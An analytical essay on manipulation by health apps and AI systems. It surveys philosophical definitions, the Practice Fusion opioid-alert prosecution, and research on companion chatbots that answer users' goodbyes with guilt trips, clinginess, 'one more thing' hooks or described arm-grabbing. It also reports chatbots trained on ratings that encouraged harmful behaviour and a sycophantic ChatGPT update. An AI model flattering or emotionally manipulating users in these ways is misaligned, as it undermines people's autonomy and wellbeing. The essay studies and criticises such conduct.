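Klenk holds that someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without regard to whether it reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he prefers "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care.

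This definition deals well with Gorin's politician, who picks sound arguments only because they win votes. It also fits systems that learn from engagement. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects whatever keeps people watching. If it suggests an extremist video, it does so for that reason, not because the video would show the viewer a good reason to watch it.

The problem with Klenk's definition is how much it covers. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children when they distract them instead of explaining things, and that planners manipulate people when they pick a default because it works, since he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. But the walking prompt may count too. If the software sends whichever message has produced the most steps, its choice has nothing to do with revealing reasons, even though the woman asked for the prompts and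 is pleased with them. The app's designers could reply that they wrote every message to remind people why they wanted to walk, and that the algorithm decides only when to send it. That seems a fair answer, but it depends on who wrote the messages and why. Klenk says a key challenge for his view is to avoid classing too much AI output as manipulative.

### Doing without a definition

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Cohen (2025) concludes that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a machine. How apt the description is depends on several features, none of them essential: whether the manipulator intends to work on someone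 in this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological weaknesses, conceals what he is doing, affects her in ways she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation.

On this account, cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation with no sharp boundary. This matches how people use the word and explains why each of the other accounts seems right about some examples. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a message is acceptable, since the answer will often be "to some extent". Others accept a rough definition for a particular purpose. Sunstein, for example, thinks one would be adequate for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

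### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies each account to the four cases. Except for the parallel between the streak warning and Uber's messages, the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not these philosophers' published judgments.

| Is it manipulative? | Walking prompt she asked for | "90% survive" | Streak-loss warning | "I'll be hurt if you leave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes, if he can't tell that she chose the wording to sway him | Only if the timing or targeting is hidden | Yes, if he believes it |
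| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes, if it is meant to make him misjudge the risk | Yes, if it is meant to distract her from better reasons | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes, if the surgeon thinks it gives him a distorted view | Yes, if the company thinks it exaggerates what she would lose | Yes |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | No | Yes, if it works by making him misjudge the risk | Yes, if she misjudges the loss or acts against her better judgment | Yes, if he believes it or stays against his better judgment |
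| Pressure (Faden and co-authors) | No | No pressure | Mildly | Yes |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Only if the message was picked purely for its effect | Yes, if she chose the wording only because it works | Yes | Yes |
| No strict definition (Cohen) | Hardly | To some extent | To some extent, and more so if targeted | Clearly |

*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a surgeon who expects a patient with throat cancer to give too much weight to the hardships of recovery. She considers telling him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five is not. Parmer argues that people can reason well while being nudged, because many mental shortcuts are good rules that people can drop when they see a better way to decide. If the patient would otherwise panic at the word "cancer", the hopeful wording might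 bring him closer to an accurate view of his chances. It might also make him too optimistic, and the surgeon can't easily tell which will happen.

Disclosure changes some of these verdicts. Suppose the surgeon in the table also tells her patient that 10% of patients die, and that she mentioned survival first because it makes people more likely to agree. Her influence is no longer hidden, so by Susser and colleagues' definition she isn't manipulating him. By the definition based on mistakes, it depends on whether the extra information corrects his view of the risk, which it may not. Klenk's definition depends on why she chose the wording, and admitting the reason afterwards doesn't change it. However, a surgeon who gives both figures so that the patient can judge for himself has chosen a different method.

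Disclosure does even less to reduce pressure. If a label under the chatbot's plea explained that the company uses such messages to keep people talking, the user would have good reason not to believe the plea, but he might still feel bad about leaving. Klenk gives a similar example about Zaire, an expert in online marketing who isn't planning to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts anyway. A notice in an app's settings that it personalises its reminders therefore addresses the objection to secrecy, but few other objections.

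### Manipulation without intention

All four cases involve somebody's aims, but the aim behind a learned nudge may be hard to find. Perhaps nobody at the drinking app's company decided to play on users' fear of losing a streak. Someone may have written twenty messages, and the software selected the one that played on that fear because it worked.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional. They point out that people expect accidents and unconscious habits to affect their decisions, and can live with that, but don't expect someone to be secretly interfering. On this view, calling an algorithm manipulative most obviously means that its designers are manipulating people through it.

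A nudge can seem manipulative even when its designer didn't intend to manipulate anyone. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to find videos and adverts that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show everyone videos calling for insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer didn't intend this, yet it is tempting to say that something has manipulated the viewers, especially the horrified ones.

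Dropping the requirement of intention would count too many influences as manipulation. Daniel, three months sober, has left a relationship centred on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced him without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

"Manipulative Machines", by the philosophers who devised these examples, proposes that a system's behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the system behaves that way. This definition excludes the stranger, whose effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way, but includes the algorithm, which shows the videos because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose.

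Klenk also replaces intention with function. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he argues that a recommendation system's influence is not accidental, because it is explained by what the system optimises for. He differs from the "Manipulative Machines" proposal on what else manipulation requires. Suppose a bandit algorithm selects plain, accurate messages because they get the most people to open an app. The proposal would not count these messages as manipulative, since they don't bypass anyone's reasoning. Klenk might, because the algorithm would have selected misleading messages if they had worked better.

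The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings seem to meet either standard. Nobody wanted them to encourage harmful behaviour, but they learned to do so with a few users because those users rated it highly.

Some philosophers prefer to say that AI systems exert a "manipulation-like" influence, and reserve "manipulation" for beings with intentions. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk asks what it is to be manipulated rather than what it is to manipulate. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, in the relevant sense, whether or not the technology has intentions. Companies don't escape responsibility on any of these views, so the choice of words matters less than it may seem. If an algorithm can manipulate people without anyone intending it, its makers have more reason to check what it does before they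 release it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives developers four features to check for instead of a single definition of manipulation. Researchers can examine each feature separately, and the learned streak warning illustrates all four.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. The drinking app's software has an incentive to send alarming warnings if it is rewarded whenever someone opens the app. It still may not send them, because it may have too little data to learn that they work. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the system plans, since only software that plans months ahead has an incentive to slowly make someone dependent on her streak.

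Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. They use this criterion to exclude flukes. A bandit algorithm tries out messages at random, so a single cruel message may be due to chance. If the software keeps sending such messages to the people who respond, and switches to something else when they stop, that looks much more like a strategy. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure intent.

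Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users about this, but users may misunderstand the software, and some will agree with almost any suggestion that it has influenced them. Even the designers may not know which weakness a complex model has learned to exploit.

Harm is just as hard to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The drinking app's user might have received no messages, random messages or a rival company's messages, and each comparison could give a different answer. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues reply that, by that definition, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises would manipulate its pupils by teaching them maths. They think people can meaningfully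 consent to influence, for example by asking a recommendation system to help them learn. The woman who asked for walking prompts also consented in this way.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is the most likely of the four features to be essential, for much the same reasons as Susser and colleagues, so Janice's guilt trip is a problem for them too. But their list is useful even to someone who disagrees, because a company can look for bad incentives before it releases a system, when it is too early to measure harm.

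### Why manipulation is wrong

Manipulation often harms people, as when the airline assistants used customers' money worries to steer them towards a voucher instead of a larger refund. But harm can't fully explain what makes a nudge manipulative. The martini lover's friends did him a favour by posting articles about calories, and he might still resent it. If harm were all that mattered, showing that paternalistic nudges work would settle the argument about them, and few of the critics would accept that.

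Someone who cares only about welfare can still object to well-meant manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation lets outsiders choose for people who probably know more about their own lives. The objection is weaker against an app whose user has told it what she wants.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Because nobody is free of outside influence, they hold that an autonomous person need only be a part-author of her life, who treats her own reasons for acting as the ones that count. A person who has been coerced can explain afterwards why she acted, but someone who has been manipulated may be unable to say why she acted or whose purposes it served.

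The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. She points out that a manipulator usually relies on the other person to make her own choice, and so doesn't take the choice away. She also thinks that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a lot of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure leave people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, even if they still do the choosing.

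A harder case for the autonomy account is manipulation that protects a person's own decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. On balance he probably does the right thing, and he helps her stick to a choice she made autonomously, but an honest way of doing so would have been better. A defender of the autonomy account can say that Irving briefly reduces Tonya's autonomy to preserve more of it later.

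The makers of many health apps would like to see themselves as Irving, with the user's resolution in place of Tonya's. The comparison is fair only if the influence serves the resolution. Parmer warns that designers can exploit people's ability to guide themselves for the designers' own ends. The drinking app's streak warning could do this. It works on the user because she is determined to drink less, and the company can use that determination to raise retention whether or not she succeeds.

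A related explanation is that manipulators treat people as tools. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If a bad reason moves someone as well as a good one, the manipulator will use it. This recalls Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Renzo thinks the principle applies even when the manipulator wants the other person to be happy, because the manipulator still doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends.

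A learning algorithm fits Mills's description almost literally, since its record of a user is largely a record of which messages influenced her. But it keeps the same kind of record on the woman who asked for walking prompts, and she doesn't seem to have a complaint. An alarm clock's owner isn't insulted that it wakes her without giving reasons, because she set it herself. Being treated like a machine in this way is probably objectionable only when someone else has arranged it for purposes the person hasn't accepted.

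Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. Critics of an app would then have to say which right it has infringed, which might make their argument more precise. Gibert has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, without inventing one for the purpose.

Almost nobody thinks manipulation is always wrong all things considered. Most people would allow an interrogator to trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that in some cases, such as a footballer faking a pass, it doesn't count against the action at all. The difference matters for a health app that uses a mildly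 manipulative message to get people to take their pills. If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, the company has a reason to look for an honest message that works as well, even if the manipulative one does far more good than harm.

Cohen rejects both views and says that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He thinks it seems bad because we judge it by the most extreme examples. People often use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities or smooth over an awkward moment, and he counts this as manipulation too. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen adds that manipulation can't be wrong *pro tanto*, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

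Part of this disagreement is about how to define manipulation. Someone with a narrower definition could agree that putting a nervous guest at ease is fine but deny that it is manipulation. Even if Cohen is right about everyday life, his examples don't tell us much about apps. A host can see how her guest is reacting, has little to gain from him, and will probably be his guest one day. A company that tests messages on a million people sees mainly whether they respond, has money at stake, and never receives such messages itself.

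### Agreement in practice

The accounts differ most on the surgeon and the streak warning. They all give a reason to call the chatbot's plea manipulative when the user believes it, but none gives a reason to say the same of a walking prompt that someone asked for and that reminds her why she wanted to walk.

They also suggest similar improvements to the streak warning. At an hour the user has chosen, the app could send: "You wanted to keep a record of your drinks. There's still time tonight, or you can fill it in tomorrow." Nothing important about that message is hidden. It reminds her of her own reason for using the app, and she loses nothing by going to sleep. Klenk could still object if the software had picked the wording only because it got the most people to open the app, and would drop it for a crueller message that did better. To satisfy him, the company would have to change what the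 software is rewarded for, or limit the messages it can choose from.

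## Health tools tuned to revenue

A health app's owner decides what its software is rewarded for, and most owners need the app to make money. The philosopher Marijn Sax thinks this need pushes popular commercial health apps towards manipulation. Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, writes about consumer apps such as MyFitnessPal, Fitbit and Headspace, and leaves aside non-profit apps and those that hospitals help to build for a specific medical problem. His argument has five steps:

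1. Every common way of making money from an app rewards the company for having more active users.
2. Companies therefore run their apps as continuous experiments in what keeps people engaged and turns them into sources of revenue.
3. By treating health as general "wellness", companies can present almost any product or activity as good for people's health.
4. The personal data and trust that allow an app to support someone also allow it to exploit her.
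5. An app that pursues engagement and conversion indiscriminately therefore risks being manipulative.

The first premise covers one-off fees, subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising and the sale of user data. Companies that earn money in these ways all want many customers, but they don't all have the same reason to take up their customers' time. Apple advised developers that "the path to monetization is through engagement". This is most obviously true of advertising, which brings in more money the longer people look at the screen. But someone who has paid a one-off fee brings in nothing extra by opening the app every day, and a subscriber who has forgotten to cancel pays as much as a frequent user and costs less to serve.

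The second premise is easier to accept because the tools are cheap and widely available. When Sax was writing, Google offered developers one tool that could track 500 kinds of event inside an app and another that could change the app's appearance for a chosen group of users. A small company could therefore run the same sort of experiments as a large one.

Sax's best example of the third premise is MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter whose home screen was mostly a lifestyle blog. A post about a day in a yoga teacher's life was really an advert for skincare products, and one about music playlists was an advert for headphones. Sax thinks such content can create weaknesses as well as exploit them, since a user who comes to see her headphones as a health matter has one more thing to worry about and buy. Sleep, stress and friendship do affect health, so defining health broadly isn't deceptive in itself,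 but it makes a company's promises harder to test because almost anyone can feel a bit better after buying something.

Sax (2021) develops the fourth premise in his dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*. He describes a running app that knows about its users' old injuries and can plan safer training for them. An advertiser could use the same record to identify users who are worried about their knees. People also have to trust an app before they will share this information with it, and a company can win that trust without deserving it.

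### Four conditions for manipulation

Under Sax's definition, someone manipulates another person's decision if four conditions hold. The manipulator acts intentionally. He pursues his own ends, and either disregards the other person's true interests or considers them only because it suits him. He targets a characteristic that he knows or guesses he can exploit. He never announces what he is doing, although the manipulation may still work if the other person finds out. Sax therefore disagrees with those who think manipulation has to be hidden. Sax imagines a former Headspace data scientist who knows all the company's techniques and still gives in to them.

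Sax acknowledges that nearly every company meets the first two conditions, so the other two have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary business. It isn't clear that they can. Sax concedes that one could stretch his definition to cover a billboard, which plays on people's desires without disclosing it. He replies that a billboard shows everyone the same message, whereas an app collects information about each user and can reach her at any time. That is a good reason to worry more about apps, but it doesn't explain why the billboard isn't manipulative too.

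The second condition also needs more support than Sax gives it. He argues that a company which maximises engagement indiscriminately is disregarding its users' interests, because more use benefits only some of them. A calorie counter that keeps prompting people to return, for example, may harm those with eating disorders. But LowSalt4Life 2 also rewarded its software for app opens, and its only aim was to improve people's diets. Using a poor proxy for benefit is therefore not enough to show disregard. Better evidence would be that a company never checked whether the proxy tracked benefit, or kept using it after finding that it didn't.

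### What the job advertisements show

Companies seldom reveal how they tune their apps, so Sax looked at their job advertisements. In October 2018 Headspace, whose meditation app had tens of millions of users, was advertising for a data analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue" and a head of growth to optimise conversion and retention. Sax writes that such advertisements "suggest (but do not prove)" that even a simple, friendly meditation app may be run to maximise engagement.

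Later in the same article he drops this caution and describes Headspace as "run like a never-ending experiment" to find out how to target each user. He then uses that description to argue that health apps meet the third condition. The advertisements show that Headspace cared about retention, as any subscription business would, but not that it searched for people's weaknesses or ignored whether meditation was helping them. Sax also cites a *Forbes* report that Headspace used data to learn when listeners lost interest in a recording, which a company would do if it wanted to make better recordings.

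Sax's clearest example of a company looking for users' weaknesses comes from outside health. In 2017 Australian journalists obtained internal Facebook documents about estimating when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. He doesn't claim that health apps do the same.

Slingshot AI's own account of its chatbot, Ash, now provides more direct evidence for Sax's second premise than inferring the target from a job advertisement. It confirms that the team selected Ash's instructions for next-day retention. But the team also checked for safety and sycophancy, so Ash isn't a clear case of the indiscriminate optimisation Sax condemns.

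Another kind of evidence comes from the screens themselves. Mildner, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Patterns*, illustrate six types of manipulative design with examples based on a popular health app:

- interrupting people repeatedly with offers they can't permanently refuse
- making a task, such as deleting an account, harder than it needs to be
- hiding or delaying relevant information, such as extra costs
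- making the company's preferred option more prominent
- forcing people to do one thing before they can do another
- playing on guilt, urgency, fear of loss or the wish to belong

These examples show that such designs exist in health apps, but not how common they are. Mildner and colleagues knew of no research on health apps comparable to the studies of dark patterns in social networks. They also point out that companies can cause the same harm by accident. One Apple Watch owner complained on Reddit that the watch kept reminding them of their fitness goals while they were ill with Covid-19, which made them feel guilty. Apple probably didn't intend this, but the reminders took no account of the illness.

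### Would dissatisfied users leave?

Sax considers a reply from an imaginary "free market optimist", who says companies have to serve their users well or lose them to competitors. Competition is certainly plentiful, as Mildner and colleagues count over 41,000 health apps in Apple's store and over 65,000 in Google's, and a user can usually install a new one in a minute. Profit and benefit to users also often go together, since a meditation app with dull recordings will calm few people and sell few subscriptions.

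Sax accepts that many people may become healthier by using commercial apps, but calls this a "contingent by-product" of the pursuit of engagement. Sax also argues that an app only has to convince people that it is serving their interests, and that they may know too little about how it influences them to tell whether it is. Without this second argument, the by-product complaint would be weak, since bakers also work for money and their customers still get good bread, though those customers can judge the bread by tasting it.

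This is a bigger problem in health than in most markets. People usually can't feel whether their blood pressure has fallen, and the heart attack they hope to avoid may be decades away. When they do feel better, they may credit the app with a recovery that would have happened anyway, so an app that doesn't improve health can still get sincere five-star reviews.

Users also depend on the seller's expertise. A woman who asks a calorie counter how little she can safely eat can't check the answer herself. She may also be frightened or ill, which leaves her with less energy to compare products and more reason to hope that one works. Sax adds that everybody needs health. Games such as Candy Crush may use the same methods as health apps to keep people playing or paying, but a player who feels exploited can give up games altogether.

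Health companies may also lose money when their products work. Mildner and colleagues give the example of a diet app whose customer reaches her target weight and no longer needs it. If such an app cost $10 a month, a version that got people to their target in three months would earn $30 from each customer before they left. A version that kept them hopeful for a year would earn $120.

Word of mouth can close the gap, but only at a rate of recommendation that few products are likely to reach. If every four successful dieters bring in three new customers, who succeed and recommend the app at the same rate, each original customer eventually leads to four sales, including the first, and the better app also earns $120. The gap is smaller for conditions that need lifelong treatment, because a company that manages someone's diabetes well keeps them as a customer.

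Changing who pays is one way to change the incentive, but it works only if the new payer wants patients to get better. In Germany, a federal institute assesses some health apps for proof that they improve care. Doctors can then prescribe the approved apps, and health insurers can cover the cost. Mildner and colleagues note that the makers of these apps have less reason to use dark patterns than companies that rely on adverts and in-app purchases, though approval doesn't directly prevent the practice.

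### The opioid maker and the pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Tens of thousands of doctors and other health workers used it. Part of the company's income came from drug makers, who paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how it made one such deal with a drug maker called "Pharma Co. X" in the document. The department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies that drug maker as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin.

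Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive, long-acting painkillers. US regulators had approved its leading product only for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term treatment when the alternatives were inadequate. When the two companies began talking in autumn 2013, they discussed using the software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales.

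By March 2015, Practice Fusion's staff knew that doctors were becoming wary of high doses and that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling. They offered Purdue an alert that would help it reach patients who had never taken opioids and patients on shorter-acting ones. The following month, an employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The staff knew that selling alerts on the basis of such returns was illegal, and the same employee told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them to Purdue in person.

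The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past records. Under its written terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. But a Practice Fusion employee reported privately that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main aim.

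The finished tool, which went live on 6 July 2016, had three parts. The first prompted doctors to record a patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third was an instruction to the doctor to create a treatment plan, with a menu of options. The menu included opioids, even extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, including for patients who had never taken an opioid.

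The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published new guidelines that March. The guidelines advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain, and to start with short-acting opioids if they prescribed any. Employees of both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but left this advice out.

The alert was a nudge by the usual definition. It removed no options, and the doctors themselves were not paid to prescribe anything. It also appears to meet all four of Sax's conditions. The companies designed it deliberately, for Purdue's benefit, and concealed its purpose. They exploited a weakness, doctors' habit of trusting prompts that look like neutral medical guidance. The case for calling it manipulative is much stronger than the case against Headspace, because the companies' own emails and spreadsheets show what they intended.

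At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits. A Purdue lawyer there had doubts and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The documents Practice Fusion sent for legal review didn't explain the commercial aim. By the time the alert ended in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times.

On 27 January 2020, prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so. They agreed to defer prosecution on certain conditions, including that an independent body approve any future sponsored alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company's total payment comprised a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered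 allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and false claims about what the software could do. The company did not admit these allegations. In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies, one of which concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

### Did the alert change what doctors prescribed?

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That doesn't prove the alert was responsible, since it appeared for patients in pain. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, therefore compared how prescriptions changed between 2013 and 2021 for two groups: doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software in 2011, long before the alert, and doctors who had joined the same federal scheme using other software.

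The two groups had followed similar trends before 2015. From 2016 to 2018, the Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison group. From 2019 to 2021, almost all of it after the alert had ended, they made 11.6% more. The later average is higher because the gap grew steadily while the alert was running and then levelled off, so the earlier average includes a period when the alert had hardly begun to have an effect.

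Li and Zhou conclude that the alert changed doctors' habits. The extra prescriptions went to a larger number of patients, with no increase in the amount each received, and the effect was about the same among doctors who had moved to a new area or employer. These findings count against the possibility that patients who had become addicted kept coming back for more. But the doctors had chosen their own software, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 2.3 additional long-acting opioid prescriptions per 10,000 claims, but it is still a serious harm because the drugs are so dangerous and the alert appeared hundreds of millions of times.

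In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue its own analysis, in which only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it examined. Those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well. But a doctor with a handful of such patients couldn't have seen the pattern, and Practice Fusion, which could, was being paid to increase prescriptions.

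### If software had learned the rule

People designed the pain alert without machine learning. They chose the pain scores that triggered it, wrote the menu and edited the wording, and the software applied the same rules to everyone.

In March 2018, when the pain alert had been appearing on doctors' screens for 20 months, three Stanford researchers warned that machine-learning systems might do something similar. In *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) pointed out that companies could program clinical software to recommend drugs, tests or devices in which they had a financial stake, without the doctors who used it knowing.

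Char and colleagues also worried about quality scores, which affect hospitals' reputations and payments. A system could learn to steer doctors towards whatever raises the score, whether or not patients get better care. Practice Fusion's contract shows how easily a quality measure can serve another purpose. It cited an official measure that called for a follow-up plan when a patient was in pain, which gave the companies a respectable reason to prompt doctors about treatment. In Stanford Medicine's *Researchers say use of AI in medicine raises ethical questions* (2018), Magnus raised the possibility of algorithms designed to save money, with treatment depending on a patient's insurance. Such a system might harm patients by prompting too little care rather than too much.

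A machine-learning version of the pain alert would need only harmless-looking prompts and a reward each time a doctor prescribed the sponsor's drug. The software could vary when it asked for a pain score, which treatments it listed first and which doctors it prompted. If asking about pain at the end of a busy afternoon led to more prescriptions, it might learn to ask then more often, even if none of its messages mentioned opioids. Li and Zhou found that doctors with less experience of long-acting opioids were more susceptible to the original alert. The software could learn to concentrate on these doctors without being programmed to look for inexperience.

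Even without a drug company's involvement, a vendor that rewarded its software whenever doctors accepted a suggestion could end up with prompts that were easy to accept but not necessarily good medical advice.

Such a system would also be harder to investigate. Anyone who saw the original alert could compare its menu with the official guidelines, and prosecutors had emails in which employees discussed increasing sales. With a learned alert, each doctor might see a different set of prompts that is reasonable on its own. To find the bias, investigators would need to know what the software was rewarded for and compare the prompts shown to thousands of doctors with what those doctors then prescribed.

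## Chatbots and companions that keep people talking

Outsiders can study a chatbot more easily than a clinical alert, because anyone can say goodbye to it and record the reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded the replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used an emotional tactic that could delay the user's exit, while the sixth app's replies used none.

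The researchers chose to study goodbyes because someone who says one has clearly decided to stop. Phrases such as "gtg" or "ttyl" appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer chatbots. The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, so heavy users are the most likely to tell the software they are leaving.

### Twelve hundred goodbyes

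The replies came from real apps, but the users were simulated. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, played a person making small talk and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

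- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she will miss
- implying that her departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing her with questions
- carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing her arm

PolyBuzz used at least one of these in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, the well-being app from the student trial described earlier, used none. The 37% average excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

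The count also depends on what one considers manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies were like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning any harm. Even if we exclude those, about a quarter of the five apps' replies used one of the other tactics.

The source of the replies is less clear. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai's users create characters themselves. A jealous boyfriend character who grabs the user's arm may be behaving as somebody wrote him to. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics result from training, developers' instructions or some side effect. The audit measures how common such replies are after a short chat, but it doesn't show whether any company wanted them.

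Flourish shows that a chatbot can accept a goodbye gracefully. De Freitas and colleagues expected it to, because the app focuses on mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. With only one such app, we can't tell whether its purpose, its finances or simply its choice of character made the difference.

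### Staying without enjoying it

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. The software randomly chose Jessie's reply from a plain farewell and five lines based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

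| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

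People stayed longest when the chatbot promised one more thing, which added about 82 seconds to the conversation. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain farewell.

Afterwards, people rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt at Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped to explain why the promise of one more thing worked. Anger went with more messages and more words after all five lines, probably because people stopped to tell the chatbot off, but it didn't go with more time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence that the lines work, because the researchers assigned the lines at random but could only ask people about their feelings.

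Many people kept replying to the chatbot while trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered the manipulative message, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Over 40% were polite about it. One participant, after the chatbot had "grabbed" their arm, offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient. When a chatbot called Jessie pleaded with one person, they told it that it was about to stop existing.

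In the second experiment, the promise was equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it needs very little prior relationship to work.

As the last column of the table shows, clingy and controlling replies made people want to quit, which gives companies a reason to remove them. Promising one more thing did not make people want to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that compared all five lines on both time spent chatting and cancellations would keep that one. Competition may therefore remove the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one in use.

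An extra minute and a half does little harm in itself. The participants were paid and didn't already know Jessie, and the researchers didn't follow them to see whether they came back or slept badly. The harm would depend on repetition, for instance if a companion delayed a lonely user every night. People who have talked to the same character for months may also feel guilty about leaving, which the participants didn't with Jessie.

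### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it reaches far more people than any companion app. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

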